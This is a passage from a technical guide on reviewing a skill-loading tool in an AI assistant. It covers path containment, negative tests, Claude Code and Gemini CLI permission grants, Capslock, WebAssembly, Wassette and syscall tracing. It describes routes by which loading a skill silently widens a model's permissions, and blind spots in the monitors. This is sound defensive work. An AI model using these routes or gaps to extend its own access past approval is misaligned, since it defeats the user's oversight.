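Go's os.Root, added in version 1.24, offers similar protection on several operating systems. The host needs roughly three calls, and must stop if any of them returns an error:

```
root, err := os.OpenRoot("/app/skills/expense-report")   // at startup
f, err    := root.Open(file)                             // at each request
info, err := f.Stat()                                    // type and size
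```

The third call examines the file that the host has already opened, so nobody can swap in a different file before the host reads it. Neil suggests that code joining a fixed directory to an externally supplied file name should probably use os.Root, and this rule of thumb also works for review.

A root follows links that stay inside the directory and rejects those that lead out. According to the comments in Go's source, it also rejects absolute links. It doesn't block device files, special files under /proc, or Linux bind mounts, which make a directory appear at a second location. Neil accepts the lack of protection against bind mounts because creating one requires administrator rights, whereas ordinary users can create links.

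Neither os.Root nor openat2 detects a hard link, which is a second name for an existing file, because looking it up never leaves the folder. The host must also choose the right directory at the start. If /app/skills/expense-report were a symbolic link to Ana's home directory, OpenRoot would follow it and confine the model there.

The race remains possible when Go code runs in a JavaScript environment, because os.Root then uses the file functions of Node.js, which lack the openat family. Hosts written in JavaScript have the same limitation, so the developers of the MCP filesystem server, a JavaScript package, cannot prevent the race with Node's standard file functions alone. A JavaScript host with a few known files can avoid the problem by looking them up by name.

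### Negative tests for supporting files

When the link flaw was discovered, Zed's code already had a test checking that ".." was blocked. A negative test shows only that one route is blocked, so a tool that takes a path needs a test for each route.

Ana's developer could put a file with a unique string outside the expense-report folder and run the requests below. Each request must return an error, and no response may contain the string.

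| Request | Mistake it would reveal |
|---|---|
| A path that uses ".." to leave the folder | No resolution of the path |
| An absolute path to the outside file | Joining that lets an absolute path replace the folder |
| A file in a neighbouring folder, expense-report-old | Comparison as text |
| The SKILL.md of travel-plan, requested through expense-report | A check against the catalog's folder instead of the skill's |
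| A link to the outside file, and a file inside a linked folder | Links not resolved, or only the last one checked |
| A broken link, and a file that doesn't exist | Error handling that skips the check |
| A file that the test replaces with a link after the check | A second lookup of the path |
| A directory, and a named pipe | No check of the file's type |
| A file one byte over the size limit | A limit that covers only SKILL.md |
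| On Windows, a path with backslashes and a device name | Rules written only for Unix paths |

The named pipe test should have a time limit. Opening a named pipe can make a program wait until another program writes to it, so a host that checks the file type only after opening may hang. The host should open files in a mode that doesn't wait.

A test that races two programs against each other may pass many times by luck. A more reliable test pauses the code between the check and the opening, at a point available only in test builds, and makes the replacement there. If a single call does both, there is no point at which to pause, and the reviewer can confirm that by reading the code.

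The suite should also test the error messages. The host should give the same response for an outside file whether or not it exists. Otherwise the messages could reveal to the model which files Ana has, even if it never reads them. The suite also needs one request that succeeds, for the rates table.

### Why a "read" label limits nothing

Zed's branch gives read_skill the kind "read" from the Agent Client Protocol (ACP), a standard for communication between code editors and agents. An editor can use the kind to choose an icon or arrange its display. MCP has a similar label, readOnlyHint, which a server uses to declare that a tool doesn't modify its environment. In MCP, this label is a hint, and clients are not supposed to rely on it if they don't trust the server.

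In Zed's file, one function returns the label, and a separate function does the reading and never checks the label. If a developer changed the second function to delete files, the program would still compile and the tool would still be labeled "read".

The title Zed generates for each call is no better as evidence. The code derives it from the text of the requested path by taking the last part that isn't on a short list of common names. A request for brainstorming/SKILL.md produces "Read skill `brainstorming`", but a request for references/doc.md in the same folder produces "Read skill `doc.md`", which names the file instead of the skill.

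An accurate label can also mislead about the calls that follow. The Rust package *agent-code 0.2.1* marks its skill tool as read-only, but the label covers only loading the skill. According to a comment beside the label, the skill itself may invoke tools that change things. A host that approves read-only tools automatically would load the skill without asking, and would need separate approval rules for the tools the model calls next.

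A correct read-only label on read_skill would establish that the operation in the formula for reach is a read, but not which files it covers, so a tool that returns Ana's private key could carry the same label.

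## Claude Code and Gemini CLI: when loading a skill does more than read

Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, also labels its tools by kind. Google's *Tools reference* lists the tool that reads an MCP resource as "Read" and activate_skill, which loads a skill, as "Other". The vaguer label is safer here because activating a skill also changes which files the model may open. In Claude Code, loading a skill can also start programs.

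A reviewer can check such a product by sorting everything that happens at activation into reading, running and granting. Reading returns stored text or values. Running starts a program or sends a request. Granting changes what later tool calls may do, or whether a person must approve them. The developer's note on read_skill is accurate only if activation does nothing but read the catalog.

### What Claude Code does with a skill file

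Anthropic gives the example of a skill called pr-summary, which summarizes a pull request (a proposed change to a shared codebase). Its metadata contains `allowed-tools: Bash(gh *)`, where gh is GitHub's command-line program. Its text contains the line `` - PR diff: !`gh pr diff` ``. When the user types /pr-summary, or the model requests the skill, Claude Code goes through roughly these steps:

1. It reads SKILL.md and separates the metadata from the instructions (reading).
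2. It applies the metadata. The `allowed-tools` field approves commands that begin with "gh" (granting). If the skill declared hooks, which are actions that run automatically later, Claude Code would register them too.
3. It replaces variables in the text with their values (reading).
4. It runs each embedded command, such as `gh pr diff`, and puts the output where the command stood (running).
5. It passes the finished text to the model.

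The steps come in this order because an embedded command can use both the approvals and the variables. The model receives only the finished text and never makes a tool call for gh.

Most of the variables are harmless. For example, `${CLAUDE_SESSION_ID}` becomes the session's identifier, and `${CLAUDE_SKILL_DIR}` becomes the path of the skill's folder. `$ARGUMENTS` needs more care because the model can supply its value. Embedded commands may use the `${CLAUDE_*}` variables, and Claude Code inserts the arguments before it fills those in, so an argument from the model could end up inside a shell command. A reviewer who finds `$ARGUMENTS` in an embedded command should test whether this happens.

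A skill stored on the user's machine can also name another file with an `@` reference, and Claude Code attaches that file. This is still reading, but the file may be outside the catalog.

### Commands that run before the model sees the text

Claude Code runs embedded commands through the same Bash or PowerShell tool that the model uses, in the session's current folder and with a default timeout of two minutes. It doesn't scan the output for further commands, which is sensible because the output may contain text from strangers, such as pull request comments.

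If a command fails, Claude Code usually abandons the whole load, so the model doesn't receive the instructions. Loading the same skill twice can also give different text, so a reviewer can't compare the result with the file on disk the way a tester can with read_skill.

While loading a skill, Claude Code checks any embedded command against the user's permission rules but never prompts the user about it. A deny rule stops the load. A rule that would normally trigger a prompt also stops it, except in auto mode, where a classifier replaces most permission prompts. In that mode, the skill loads with an instruction for the model to run the command first, and the model's call then goes through the usual checks.

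The pr-summary skill passes the check because its own metadata approves gh commands. The same person wrote the command and its approval, but the user's deny and ask rules still take precedence.

This matters most for skills in a downloaded repository. According to Anthropic's documentation as of November 2026, a project skill's `allowed-tools` field applies even in a non-interactive run in a folder the user has never trusted. In August, Anthropic had said that the field took effect only after the user accepted the trust dialog. Whether the product or only its description changed, a reviewer who relied on the August description would assume a safeguard that the November documentation rules out.

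### allowed-tools pre-approves tools and does not restrict them

In Claude Code, the field lists tools the model may use without asking. Its name suggests that a skill may use only those tools, but every other tool remains available under the user's normal permission rules. Another of Anthropic's examples, a skill called commit, lists `git add`, `git commit` and `git status`. While that skill is active, the model can still request `rm`, and Claude Code handles the request as it would without the skill.

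The approval lasts until the user sends the next message, but the skill's instructions stay in the conversation. Loading the skill again renews the approval.

A different field, `disallowed-tools`, does restrict the model by removing the listed tools while the skill is active. Anthropic (2026) announced it in the week 22 release notes. This restriction also ends with the user's next message, so permanently blocking a tool requires a deny rule.

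A skill's metadata can grant permissions in Claude Code, but its text can't. Anthropic explains that Claude Code enforces permission rules itself, and that instructions in a prompt don't change what it allows. If the body of a skill told the model that it could commit without asking, Claude Code would still ask the user for approval as usual. If the metadata granted the same permission, Claude Code would commit without asking.

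Combining several sources of permission has also led to errors. Anthropic's release notes list a fix for a bug in which a skill's `allowed-tools` field bypassed an organization's rules requiring a prompt. A host that takes no permissions from skill files can't have this bug.

### Hooks that stay active after the skill loads

According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, a hook can be a shell command, a web request, a call to an MCP tool, a prompt to a language model or a subagent (a separate agent that does part of the work). Claude Code runs it automatically at a set point, such as after a tool call. A skill could declare a hook that formats each file after the model edits it.

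A skill's hooks become active when someone invokes the skill and stay active for the rest of the session, so they outlast the approvals in `allowed-tools`, which may end after a single exchange. A reviewer who watches only the activation call might see no program start, even though the call registered a hook that will run one an hour later.

### Settings that turn these features off

| Feature | Setting | Effect |
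|---|---|---|
| Embedded commands | `disableSkillShellExecution` | Replaces each command with a notice, except in bundled skills and those managed by the organization |
| Pre-approved tools | `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly` | Ignores `allowed-tools` in personal and project skills |
| All hooks | `disableAllHooks` | Turns hooks off |
| Hooks in personal and project skills | `strictPluginOnlyCustomization`, with hooks listed | Stops these hooks and, with some exceptions, cancels the tool approvals of any skill that declares them |
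| Loading by the model | A deny rule for the Skill tool | Stops the model from loading skills |

The name `disableAllHooks` comes from a third-party summary of the documentation on SkillsMP, so an administrator should confirm it before relying on it. An organization should put these restrictions in its managed settings, which Anthropic gives the highest priority and which users can't override.

When a user signs in with a claude.ai account, Claude Code downloads the skills enabled for that account. In a terminal session on the user's machine, it already treats these skills almost as plain text. It doesn't run their embedded commands, attach files named by `@` references, or substitute values for two of the variables. In a cloud session it runs the commands, because an isolated container limits the damage they can do.

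However, the downloaded skills keep their `allowed-tools` approvals, so Claude Code only partly limits what loading them can run and grant. Oddly, it also treats a skill from the user's own account more strictly than one from a stranger's repository, whose commands it may run on the same machine.

### Gemini CLI asks first, then opens the folder

Google replaced Gemini CLI with Antigravity CLI for unpaid and Google One users in June 2026, but still publishes documentation for Gemini CLI. Only the model can call activate_skill. Google's overview of skills in Gemini CLI describes five steps:

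1. At the start of a session, Gemini CLI puts the names and descriptions of all enabled skills into the system prompt (reading).
2. The model calls activate_skill with a name from the tool's enum.
3. Gemini CLI asks the user for consent and shows the skill's name, its purpose and the path of its folder.
4. If the user agrees, Gemini CLI adds the instructions and the folder's structure to the conversation (reading). It also adds the folder to the paths that the model may read (granting).
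5. The model continues with the task and gives priority to the skill's guidance, within reason.

None of the five steps runs a program. The fourth step gives the model access to read the skill's supporting files, but the model needs another tool to run a script from the folder.

The grant changes a different tool from the one the model called. The file reader's code stays the same, but the tool now accepts paths it used to refuse. A reviewer who looked only at the text that activate_skill returns would miss this. The reviewer should try to read a supporting file with the file reader before and after activation and compare the results.

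Google also says that activation can give the agent new tools for a task, although the list above includes no such step. If it does, the model gains every capability those tools provide. A reviewer can check by comparing the list of tools before and after each activation.

### What the user sees and what the product grants

Gemini CLI's dialog describes the grant fairly well because it names the folder the model gains access to. Google's *Managing Agent Skills* says that Gemini CLI prompts the user every time the model activates a skill, and separately prompts about the source when someone installs a skill from a remote address.

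The path is the most useful part of the dialog because a project's skill replaces a personal skill of the same name, and a stranger could also copy the personal skill's description. Only the path would then differ.

But the user can't see from a path what the folder contains, and the approval also covers files added later, as with a trusted folder. This matters most for skills that a developer links into Gemini CLI from a working folder, since those files may change daily.

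Claude Code provides more exact information than Gemini CLI's dialog, but users have to open the skill file to find it. The `allowed-tools` field lists the approved command patterns, and the embedded commands are visible in the file. Anthropic advises users to review this field in a repository's skills before they start Claude Code there. Users who skip this review get no prompt for the embedded commands.

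### Applying the reach formula

The formula for reach, R(T ∪ {t}) \ R(T) ⊆ {read} × C, doesn't record whether a person has to approve an action first. Let A(T) be the part of R(T) that the model can carry out without approval. Pre-approving an action enlarges A(T) but leaves R(T) the same, so the reviewer has to apply the same limit to A(T) too.

Suppose a later version of Ana's assistant asks her to confirm every email. The table shows what would happen if read_skill copied each feature.

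| Feature copied by read_skill | Kind | Effect on Ana's assistant | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returning the text of SKILL.md | Reading | Three catalog reads | Yes |
| Attaching files named by `@` | Reading | Reads of any file a skill names | No |
| Embedded commands | Running | The host starts programs under Ana's account | No |
| Hooks | Running | Programs or web requests after later tool calls | No |
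| `allowed-tools: send_email` | Granting | Same reach, but emails leave without Ana's confirmation | R(T) yes, A(T) no |
| Access to the skill's folder | Granting | Nothing until someone adds a file reader | Yes, for now |

Even a harmless embedded command, such as one that prints the date, breaks the limit, because running a program goes beyond reading the catalog. The folder access in the last row has no effect today, but a developer who later adds a file reader might not know that read_skill has already extended the reader's permissions.

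All six versions would use the existing tool.call message, so they would pass the check of the wire surface, as read_file did.

In Claude Code, an embedded command adds less, since the model usually has a shell already and R(T) contains most of what the command could do. However, the command runs without the model deciding to run it and without a prompt.

The catalog can grow during a Claude Code session too. When the model reads or edits a file in a subfolder that has its own skills, Claude Code adds those skills for the rest of the session, so an ordinary file read can enlarge C. Anthropic narrowed this in November 2026 for users who turn on the sandbox for Bash commands. They now have to start Claude Code in the subfolder or move the session there to load its skills.

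### Why the products work this way

Embedded commands give the model current information. One of Anthropic's example skills inserts the output of `git diff HEAD`, so the model receives the user's changes along with the instructions for summarizing them. Without the command, the model would need another tool call to get the diff, and it might not make that call.

Pre-approvals reduce the number of permission prompts. A user who has just typed /commit doesn't need three more questions about git commands, and people who see too many prompts may stop reading them. Gemini CLI's folder access similarly covers all the supporting files with one approval. Hooks are useful for steps that must happen every time, since they don't depend on the model following an instruction.

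These are good reasons for a programmer who writes their own skills and already lets the agent use a shell, but they are weaker for a skill from someone else's repository. Ana's assistant has no shell, and its three skills only need to contain instructions for a task.

### Three rules for read_skill

**The host returns the body of SKILL.md exactly as stored**, without filling in variables, attaching files or running commands. The pseudocode for read_skill already does this, but a later developer might add variable substitution for convenience. The test suite can catch such changes with a skill whose body contains `$ARGUMENTS`, an `@` reference to a private file and an embedded command that creates a file. The test passes only if the returned text matches the stored body byte for byte and the command has not created the file.

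If travel-plan needs Ana's appointments, its instructions can include a step for the model to call list_events. This adds one more exchange with the model, but the request goes through the dispatcher like any other. Claude Code's auto mode uses much the same approach for embedded commands that would otherwise need approval.

The host keeps only the name and description from a skill's metadata and discards the rest, including executable fields such as `hooks`, `shell` and `allowed-tools`. MCP also needs a rule for these fields, because in MCP they can come from a server.

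Silently discarding a field could confuse a developer who copied a skill from Claude Code and expected its hooks to run. Since Ana's skills ship with the application, the build can instead fail when it finds an unexpected field. Uploading a skill to claude.ai similarly fails if the metadata has any field outside the six in the Agent Skills standard. But `allowed-tools` is one of those six, so Ana's developer needs a shorter list of allowed fields that omits it.

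**Loading a skill changes no permission.** After read_skill returns, the dispatcher must have the same entries as before, and every tool the same limits and confirmation rules. A test can record these before and after loading each of the three skills. It should also request the same email before and after each load and check that Ana gets the same confirmation dialog both times.

The rule also excludes fields like `disallowed-tools`. Removing a tool would satisfy the formula, but the host would need code to restore it later, and a reviewer would have to check that the code restores exactly the tools the model had before.

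## Capslock and WebAssembly components: listing what a tool's code can reach

The source of read_skill takes a minute to read, but most tools are longer and call libraries that call other libraries, any of which could open a file. A reviewer who can't read all that code can use Capslock to trace its calls. The developer can also run the tool as a WebAssembly component, which can use only the functions its host supplies. A system-call tracer records the system calls a running host makes.

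### How Capslock follows calls

Google's *Capslock* (2023) introduced a command-line program that reports which privileged operations a Go package can perform, in its own code or through its dependencies. It works roughly as follows:

1. Capslock loads the source code of the package and everything it imports, using the same files that Go's compiler would.
2. It builds a call graph, a map of which functions may call which. Some calls go through an interface, where the function that runs depends on the type of a value. For these, Capslock's *Know what your dependencies can do* names a technique called Variable Type Analysis, which works out the types the value could have.
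3. It assigns categories to functions in Go's standard library, first by package and then by function. Everything in the `os` package starts in the category OPERATING_SYSTEM, for example, but `os.Chown`, which changes a file's owner, is in FILES.
4. It reports each function that can reach a privileged one, with an example of the call path.

Google's list of categories covers the four kinds of host capability:

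| Host capability | Capslock category | What else the category includes |
|---|---|---|
| Files | FILES | Writing, deleting, links and permissions, as well as reading |
| Processes | EXEC | Nothing else |
| Environment variables | READ_SYSTEM_STATE and MODIFY_SYSTEM_STATE | The working directory, process ID and network interfaces |
| Network | NETWORK | Connections to other programs on the same machine |

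Other categories mark code that Capslock can't fully follow. CGO means the package calls native code, usually written in C. REFLECT means it uses reflection, which lets a program choose a function while it runs. UNSAFE_POINTER, ARBITRARY_EXECUTION and UNANALYZED are similar warnings. A reviewer should treat each as a sign that the code might use any of the four host capabilities.

Capslock can also report operations that never happen. In an example from Google's *Caveats*, a function reads a file only if one of its arguments is true. Capslock assumes that any branch may run, so it reports FILES even for a caller that always passes false.

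Large projects produce many such reports. deps.dev's *github.com/google/trillian* lists 14 direct and 848 indirect entries under Exec for one Go module. According to deps.dev, 9% of Go packages have an indirect dependency that uses `os/exec`, the package for starting programs. A full list is hard to review, but a list of what one change added is usually short.

### Comparing the host before and after

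Suppose Ana's developer wrote the host in Go and put read_skill on a branch called add-read-skill. Following Google's *Using Capslock*, the reviewer would save a report from the main branch and compare the new branch with it:

```
git switch main
capslock -packages ./... -output=json > before.json
git switch add-read-skill
capslock -packages ./... -output=compare before.json
```

According to Google's *capslock* (2025), the last command exits with status 1 if it finds a difference, so an automated build can stop when that happens. Google's *capslock-git-diff* (2025) describes a shortcut that compares two revisions directly. Both runs should use the same version of Capslock, because Google may change the categories before version 1.0.

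This comparison has a serious weakness in Ana's case. Her host already reads calendar files and sends email, so the dispatcher's package has FILES and NETWORK before the change. If read_skill opened her private key, the package's categories would stay the same, and the comparison could show no difference.

The developer can fix this by putting read_skill in its own package, `readskill`, and the startup code that loads the catalog in another. The comparison should then show FILES for the loader and nothing for `readskill`. The dispatcher should also parse the JSON arguments and pass read_skill a plain string. Go's JSON package uses reflection, so parsing inside `readskill` could add a REFLECT entry that someone would have to investigate.

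git-pkgs' *capcheck* (2026) turns the comparison into a routine check. The developer commits a baseline file, and the build fails when a package gains a category. The error message shows the call path, such as one that runs from an upload handler through an image library to `os/exec`.

The sample configuration for capcheck ignores FILES, NETWORK, REFLECT and RUNTIME because they are noisy for most projects. A reviewer of read_skill needs to see FILES, NETWORK and REFLECT, so the developer should remove those three from the ignore list. A finer setting makes capcheck report each new function that reaches an existing category. This could catch a carelessly written read_skill even in a shared package, although the baseline file becomes larger and changes more often.

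Results also depend on the operating system, because Go compiles different files for each one. If Ana's assistant ships for Windows, macOS and Linux, the reviewer needs three baselines. The Capslock project lists a Java version and an experimental Rust version, but none for JavaScript or TypeScript.

### The object behind an fs.FS

A Go package can read files without containing any code that opens files on disk. The standard library has an interface called fs.FS with one method, Open, which takes a name and returns a file to read. The caller chooses the object that implements the interface, and that object may represent a folder, an archive or a set of files compiled into the program.

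pkg.go.dev's *skills* (2026) documents a read-only skill repository that works this way. Its NewRepository function takes an fs.FS and returns an object that can list skills, load one by name and open a supporting file. It doesn't run scripts. By default it refuses a catalog with more than 512 entries or a skill larger than one megabyte.

Two hosts could create a repository like this:

```go
// Host A: three skills compiled into the program
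repo, err := skills.NewRepository(builtIn, skills.RepositoryConfig{})

// Host B: everything under /home
repo, err := skills.NewRepository(os.DirFS("/home"), skills.RepositoryConfig{})
```

The repository code is identical in both hosts. In host A, it can return only text that the developer shipped. In host B, "ana" is a valid skill name that maps to Ana's home directory, so a request for that skill's supporting file `.ssh/id_ed25519` could return her private key unless the repository first checks that the directory contains a SKILL.md.

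A reviewer can't see this difference by running Capslock on the repository package alone. The repository calls Open through an interface, so what Open does depends on the objects the caller passes in, and that run doesn't include the caller. The reviewer therefore has to analyze the host's main package as well. The reviewer also has to read the argument to `os.DirFS`, because the FILES capability doesn't identify which folder the host opened.

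A second function in the package, NewDirectoryRepository, takes the path of a real folder and rejects symbolic links that lead out of it. NewRepository is guaranteed only to reject paths that use ".." to leave the skill's folder. An object from `os.DirFS` follows symbolic links that lead outside, while one from `os.Root` rejects them.

The interface also doesn't fully enforce read-only access. A file opened through `os.DirFS` is an `os.File` underneath, so Go code can convert it back to that type and call its Chmod method, which changes the file's permissions. A reviewer should search the repository code for such conversions.

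### Helix: file access in a separate package

The *skills* package contains both constructors, so Capslock will probably report FILES for it even if a host uses only compiled-in skills. Helix, a TypeScript framework for agents, puts the equivalent code in separate packages. According to Helix Agents' *Skills: progressive disclosure for agent capabilities* (2026), the core package contains the SkillProvider interface and a provider for skills written directly in code. The provider that reads SKILL.md folders is in a second package, *@helix-agents/skill-fs*, which imports Node's file functions.

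Helix made this split for portability. The core package has to run on Cloudflare Workers, a hosting service, so the design rules out Node's file module there. The split also helps reviewers, who can search the core package for imports of `node:fs` and check whether the application installs skill-fs. Developers can also have the automated build reject `node:fs` imports in the core package.

With the in-code provider, Helix's two tools, load_skill and read_skill_file, mostly return stored text. The provider uses a supporting file's path only as a lookup key. However, the developer may supply a function in place of a file's text. Helix calls that function when the model requests the file, and the function can do anything the process can do.

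The package boundary doesn't restrict the rest of the process either, because any other library in a Node application can normally import `node:fs`. The search shows only that Helix's core doesn't open files, so the reviewer still has to check the application's own code and its other dependencies.

### How often Capslock finds a new operation

Cesarano, Monperrus and Natella (2025) compared Capslock with their own tool, GoLeash, which monitors Go programs as they run. They inserted malicious code into five Go projects, including Kubernetes, one package at a time. They counted the code as detected if a tool reported a capability category that the package didn't have before.

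One type of malicious code collected system configuration data and sent it to a remote server. Adding up the results for the five projects gives these totals:

| Packages | Number | Detected by Capslock | Detected by GoLeash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run during the test, and analyzed by both tools | 288 | 176 | 284 |
| Run during the test, but missing from Capslock's call graph | 365 | 0 | 364 |
| Imported, but never run during the test | 1,056 | 725 | 0 |

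Many of Capslock's misses in the first row occur because it puts reading and writing files in the same category, so it doesn't detect when a package that already reads files starts writing them. This matters little for `readskill`, which starts with no categories.

The second row is more worrying, because Capslock's output omitted 365 packages that ran, which programs typically reached through reflection or plugins. An empty report for `readskill` could therefore mean that the package is harmless or that Capslock never analyzed it. The reviewer can tell which by temporarily adding a call to `os.ReadFile` and checking whether FILES appears.

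These numbers come from the developers of GoLeash, which competes with Capslock. They also wrote the malicious code, modeling it on attacks in other programming languages, because they found no public collection of malicious Go packages. The last row is still good evidence for static analysis, since GoLeash couldn't detect anything in code that didn't run.

Capslock warns about most constructs it can't follow, but not about certain data races, in which two parts of a program access the same variable at once and at least one changes it. According to Google, a race on some types of variable can make a program call any function.

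A tool can also leak data without any privileged call. Ana's host keeps her email password in memory while it sends messages. If the developer passed the host's settings to read_skill, the function could return the password, and Capslock would report nothing because returning it doesn't use a file or connection.

### A component with one import

Running the tool as a WebAssembly component closes this gap. WebAssembly is an instruction format for programs that run inside another program, the runtime. The code has its own memory and can't make system calls. To do anything beyond calculation, it has to call an import, which is a function that the host supplies. A component is a WebAssembly program packaged with a typed description of its imports and exports.

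Developers write that description in a language called WIT. A minimal one for read_skill could look like this:

```wit
package ana:skills@0.1.0;

interface catalog {
    get: func(name: string) -> option<string>;
}

world skill-reader {
    import catalog;
    export read-skill: func(name: string) -> result<string, string>;
}
```

The "world" lists everything that passes between the component and the host. The host calls read-skill with a name, and the component returns the text or an error message. The component finds the text by calling get, which the host implements with the same map lookup as before. The component can't open a file, and it can't read Ana's password because the host's memory is separate from its own.

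### Inspecting the import list

The reviewer shouldn't rely on the WIT file in the source folder, because the compiled component may import more. The command-line program wasm-tools reads the list from the component itself:

```
$ wasm-tools component wit read_skill.wasm
package root:component;

world root {
  import ana:skills/catalog@0.1.0;

  export read-skill: func(name: string) -> result<string, string>;
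}
```

This list covers every library inside the component, whatever its language. Reflection or C code in the component can still call only `get`. The list can therefore reliably rule out a capability for code inside the component, which Capslock often can't do.

A real list is often longer. Many compilers add imports from the WebAssembly System Interface (WASI), a standard set of host functions, because a language's standard library expects them. The names show what to look for:

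- `wasi:filesystem` gives access to files
- `wasi:cli/environment` gives access to environment variables
- `wasi:sockets` and `wasi:http` give access to the network

WASI 0.2 has no interface for starting other programs.

A component that imports `wasi:filesystem` can open files only in folders that the host provides, and the host may provide none, so an import doesn't always mean access. The developer should still choose a compiler target that leaves out the WASI functions, because a shorter import list is easier to review.

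A short import list can also be misleading, because it shows which host functions the component can call but not what those functions do. If the host built a file path from the name instead of using the map, `get` would need a containment check, but the import list would be the same. The reviewer still has to read the host function behind each import, and Capslock can help with that if the host is written in Go.

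The list also covers only the compiled file that was inspected. A host that downloads components may later receive a version with different imports, so it should either accept only a file with a known checksum or repeat the inspection before loading each new version.

For Ana's three skills, a component isn't worth the trouble. The developer would wrap one map lookup in another and add a runtime that may have its own bugs. The method makes more sense for a tool from another company, or for a complicated parser that processes files from strangers.

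### Wassette's permission policies

Microsoft's *Introducing Wassette* (2025) presents a runtime that offers WebAssembly components to AI agents as tools. Wassette is an MCP server, so an agent that supports MCP can connect to it. Developers have to rewrite existing MCP servers as components to run them in Wassette.

A component starts with no permissions, and a policy file adds them. In the format shown in Microsoft's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, a policy for a read_skill component that reads files could be:

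```yaml
version: "1.0"
description: "Read three skills"
permissions:
  storage:
    allow:
      - uri: "fs://skills/meeting-notes/SKILL.md"
        access: ["read"]
      - uri: "fs://skills/expense-report/SKILL.md"
        access: ["read"]
      - uri: "fs://skills/travel-plan/SKILL.md"
        access: ["read"]
```

The sandbox blocks every other file and all network access. If a bug in the component let the model choose any path, the model would still get only these three texts, so the policy is useful even when nobody has reviewed the component's code. A broader entry such as `fs://skills/**` would also cover the reimbursement rates and anything that someone adds later.

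Wassette has built-in tools that change permissions, including `grant-storage-permission`, `grant-network-permission` and `grant-environment-variable-permission`. An agent can also request that Wassette load more components. In Microsoft's demonstration, GitHub Copilot prompts the user for confirmation before loading a component from an online registry.

These tools affect the model's reach in the same way import_skill did. A model that can load a component for reading files and then grant it Ana's home directory can read far more than three skills. Asking Ana to confirm each grant reduces what the model can do without approval, A(T), but the files remain in R(T). Microsoft's *Permission System Design* explains that Wassette restores policies after a restart, so a grant that Ana approves carelessly could also persist.

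If the developer used Wassette for Ana's assistant, the model should therefore not receive the tools for loading components or granting permissions. The developer can set permissions with the command-line instructions in Microsoft's *Managing Permissions*, and the reviewer can print the resulting policy with `wassette policy get`. Wassette would also be a second server that accepts messages, so using it would change the wire surface.

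### Recording system calls

A program opens files, starts other programs and makes network connections through system calls, which are requests to the operating system. A tracer records these calls whatever language the program is written in. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) describes two ways to do this on Linux. Tracers based on ptrace are precise but can slow a program considerably, because the system has to switch between the program and the tracer. Tracers based on eBPF run small programs inside the Linux kernel, which avoids much of this slowdown.

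For a short comparison, speed hardly matters, so the reviewer of Ana's assistant can use strace, a common ptrace-based tool:

```
strace -f -e trace=%file,%process,%network -o before.log ./host-before
strace -f -e trace=%file,%process,%network -o after.log  ./host-after
```

A script sends the same tool.call messages to each version. The reviewer then removes process IDs and temporary file names from both logs and compares the files opened, programs started and connections made. Running each version several times helps, because some entries vary between runs.

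| Step in the script | Host before the change | Host after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Startup | Opens its settings and the calendar | Also opens the skills folder and three SKILL.md files |
| list_events and send_email | Reads the calendar and connects to the mail server | The same |
| read_skill with each of the three names | Opens nothing and returns an error | Opens nothing and returns the text |
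| read_skill with "../../notes" and other unknown names | Opens nothing and returns an error | The same |

The third row is the most informative. The host loaded the catalog at startup, so a file access during a read_skill call means the code doesn't work as the developer described. A host that reads the skill from disk on each call would open one SKILL.md, and the reviewer would check its path.

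It can be hard to tell which part of the host made a system call. If the calendar refreshes in the background during the test, its file accesses appear among those of read_skill. GoLeash solves this for Go programs by tracing each system call back through the chain of function calls to the package responsible.

In experiments by Cesarano and colleagues, GoLeash detected 98% of 3,265 altered programs, which covered five types of malicious code. A policy for the whole application that didn't distinguish between packages detected 32%, because malicious code often used operations that another part of the program already needed. Ana's reviewer can get some of the same benefit with less effort by turning off background work and sending one message at a time.

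### What a trace leaves out

Reading an environment variable normally requires no system call, because the process already has the values in memory. The trace therefore covers only three of the four host capabilities. For the fourth, the reviewer can look for READ_SYSTEM_STATE in Capslock's report. A test can also put a unique string in an environment variable and check that no response contains it, although this would miss a tool that reads the variable without returning its value.

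The host may also get data through something it opened earlier, such as a database connection. A new query appears as more traffic on that connection, so this strace command may not show it as a new file or connection. On Linux, a program can also submit file operations through a shared queue called io_uring, and strace doesn't show each one as a separate call.

The main limitation of a trace is that it covers only what happened during the test. A `read_skill` function that opened Ana's private key on its hundredth call would pass a script that calls it ten times. Looking for such a condition in the source code is more reliable than guessing how many calls to try. Capslock would report the file access in `readskill` regardless of the condition, as long as it could follow the call.

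Tracing the program after release would cover more of its behavior. *AgentSight* (2025) uses eBPF to observe an agent's encrypted network traffic and system calls, so a developer can relate the text exchanged with the model to what happened on the machine. GoLeash can also stop a program that performs an operation outside its policy. In five server applications, it added 1.3% to 5.1% to the processor time per request.

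Cesarano and colleagues saw no false alarms in that test, but they had built the policies from the same workloads. In normal use, a rarely used feature could trigger a false alarm, and stopping Ana's assistant while she writes an email would be a poor response. Loading an eBPF program also requires elevated privileges, which a desktop assistant shouldn't request just to monitor one lookup function. The developer can run the tracer on a test machine instead.

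## Skills over the Model Context Protocol: reusing an existing read message

All of Ana's skills have so far come from a folder on her laptop. Her employer might prefer to keep expense-report on a company server, so that a change to the reimbursement rules doesn't require a new release of the assistant. MCP has an official extension for this, which began as SEP-2640. (A SEP, or Specification Enhancement Proposal, is a document that proposes a change to MCP.)

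The extension builds on resources, the read-only content that an MCP server offers to its clients, such as documents or database records. Each resource has an address, and a client fetches the resource with a `resources/read` message. MCP had this message before it had skills, so a host that already uses it can fetch a skill's text without any new kind of request. But the message can also fetch many things that aren't skills, so reusing it doesn't limit what the model can read.

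### From no new messages to at least two

According to the charter of the Skills Over MCP Working Group, SEP-2640 became final on September 13, 2026, and the specification is now in the ext-skills repository. Neither clients nor servers have to support it. In October, the consultancy IntuitionLabs still described client support as early.

*Add draft SEP for Skills Extension* (pja-ant, 2026) proposed the first version in March. The messages changed several times before the proposal became final.

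| Date in 2026 | How a client finds skills and their files | Change to the server's wire surface |
|---|---|---|
| March 17 | A filtered form of resources/list, which depended on another proposal that MCP hadn't accepted | One new field |
| March 24 | A catalog file at skill://index.json, fetched with resources/read | None |
| June 9 | The same file, plus resources/directory/read for listing a folder | One optional message type |
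| By early September | skills/list for the catalog and skills/get for one entry | Two message types |

The June date comes from the documentation of mcpkit, a Go implementation of the draft. The last row comes from Arcade's *skills over mcp explained*, which appeared between August 26 and the merge. The exact arrival date of skills/list is less certain. In June, wachterjohannes still served the catalog as skill://index.json in a PHP implementation. mcpkit's August 22 release did the same, though it may have lagged behind the draft.

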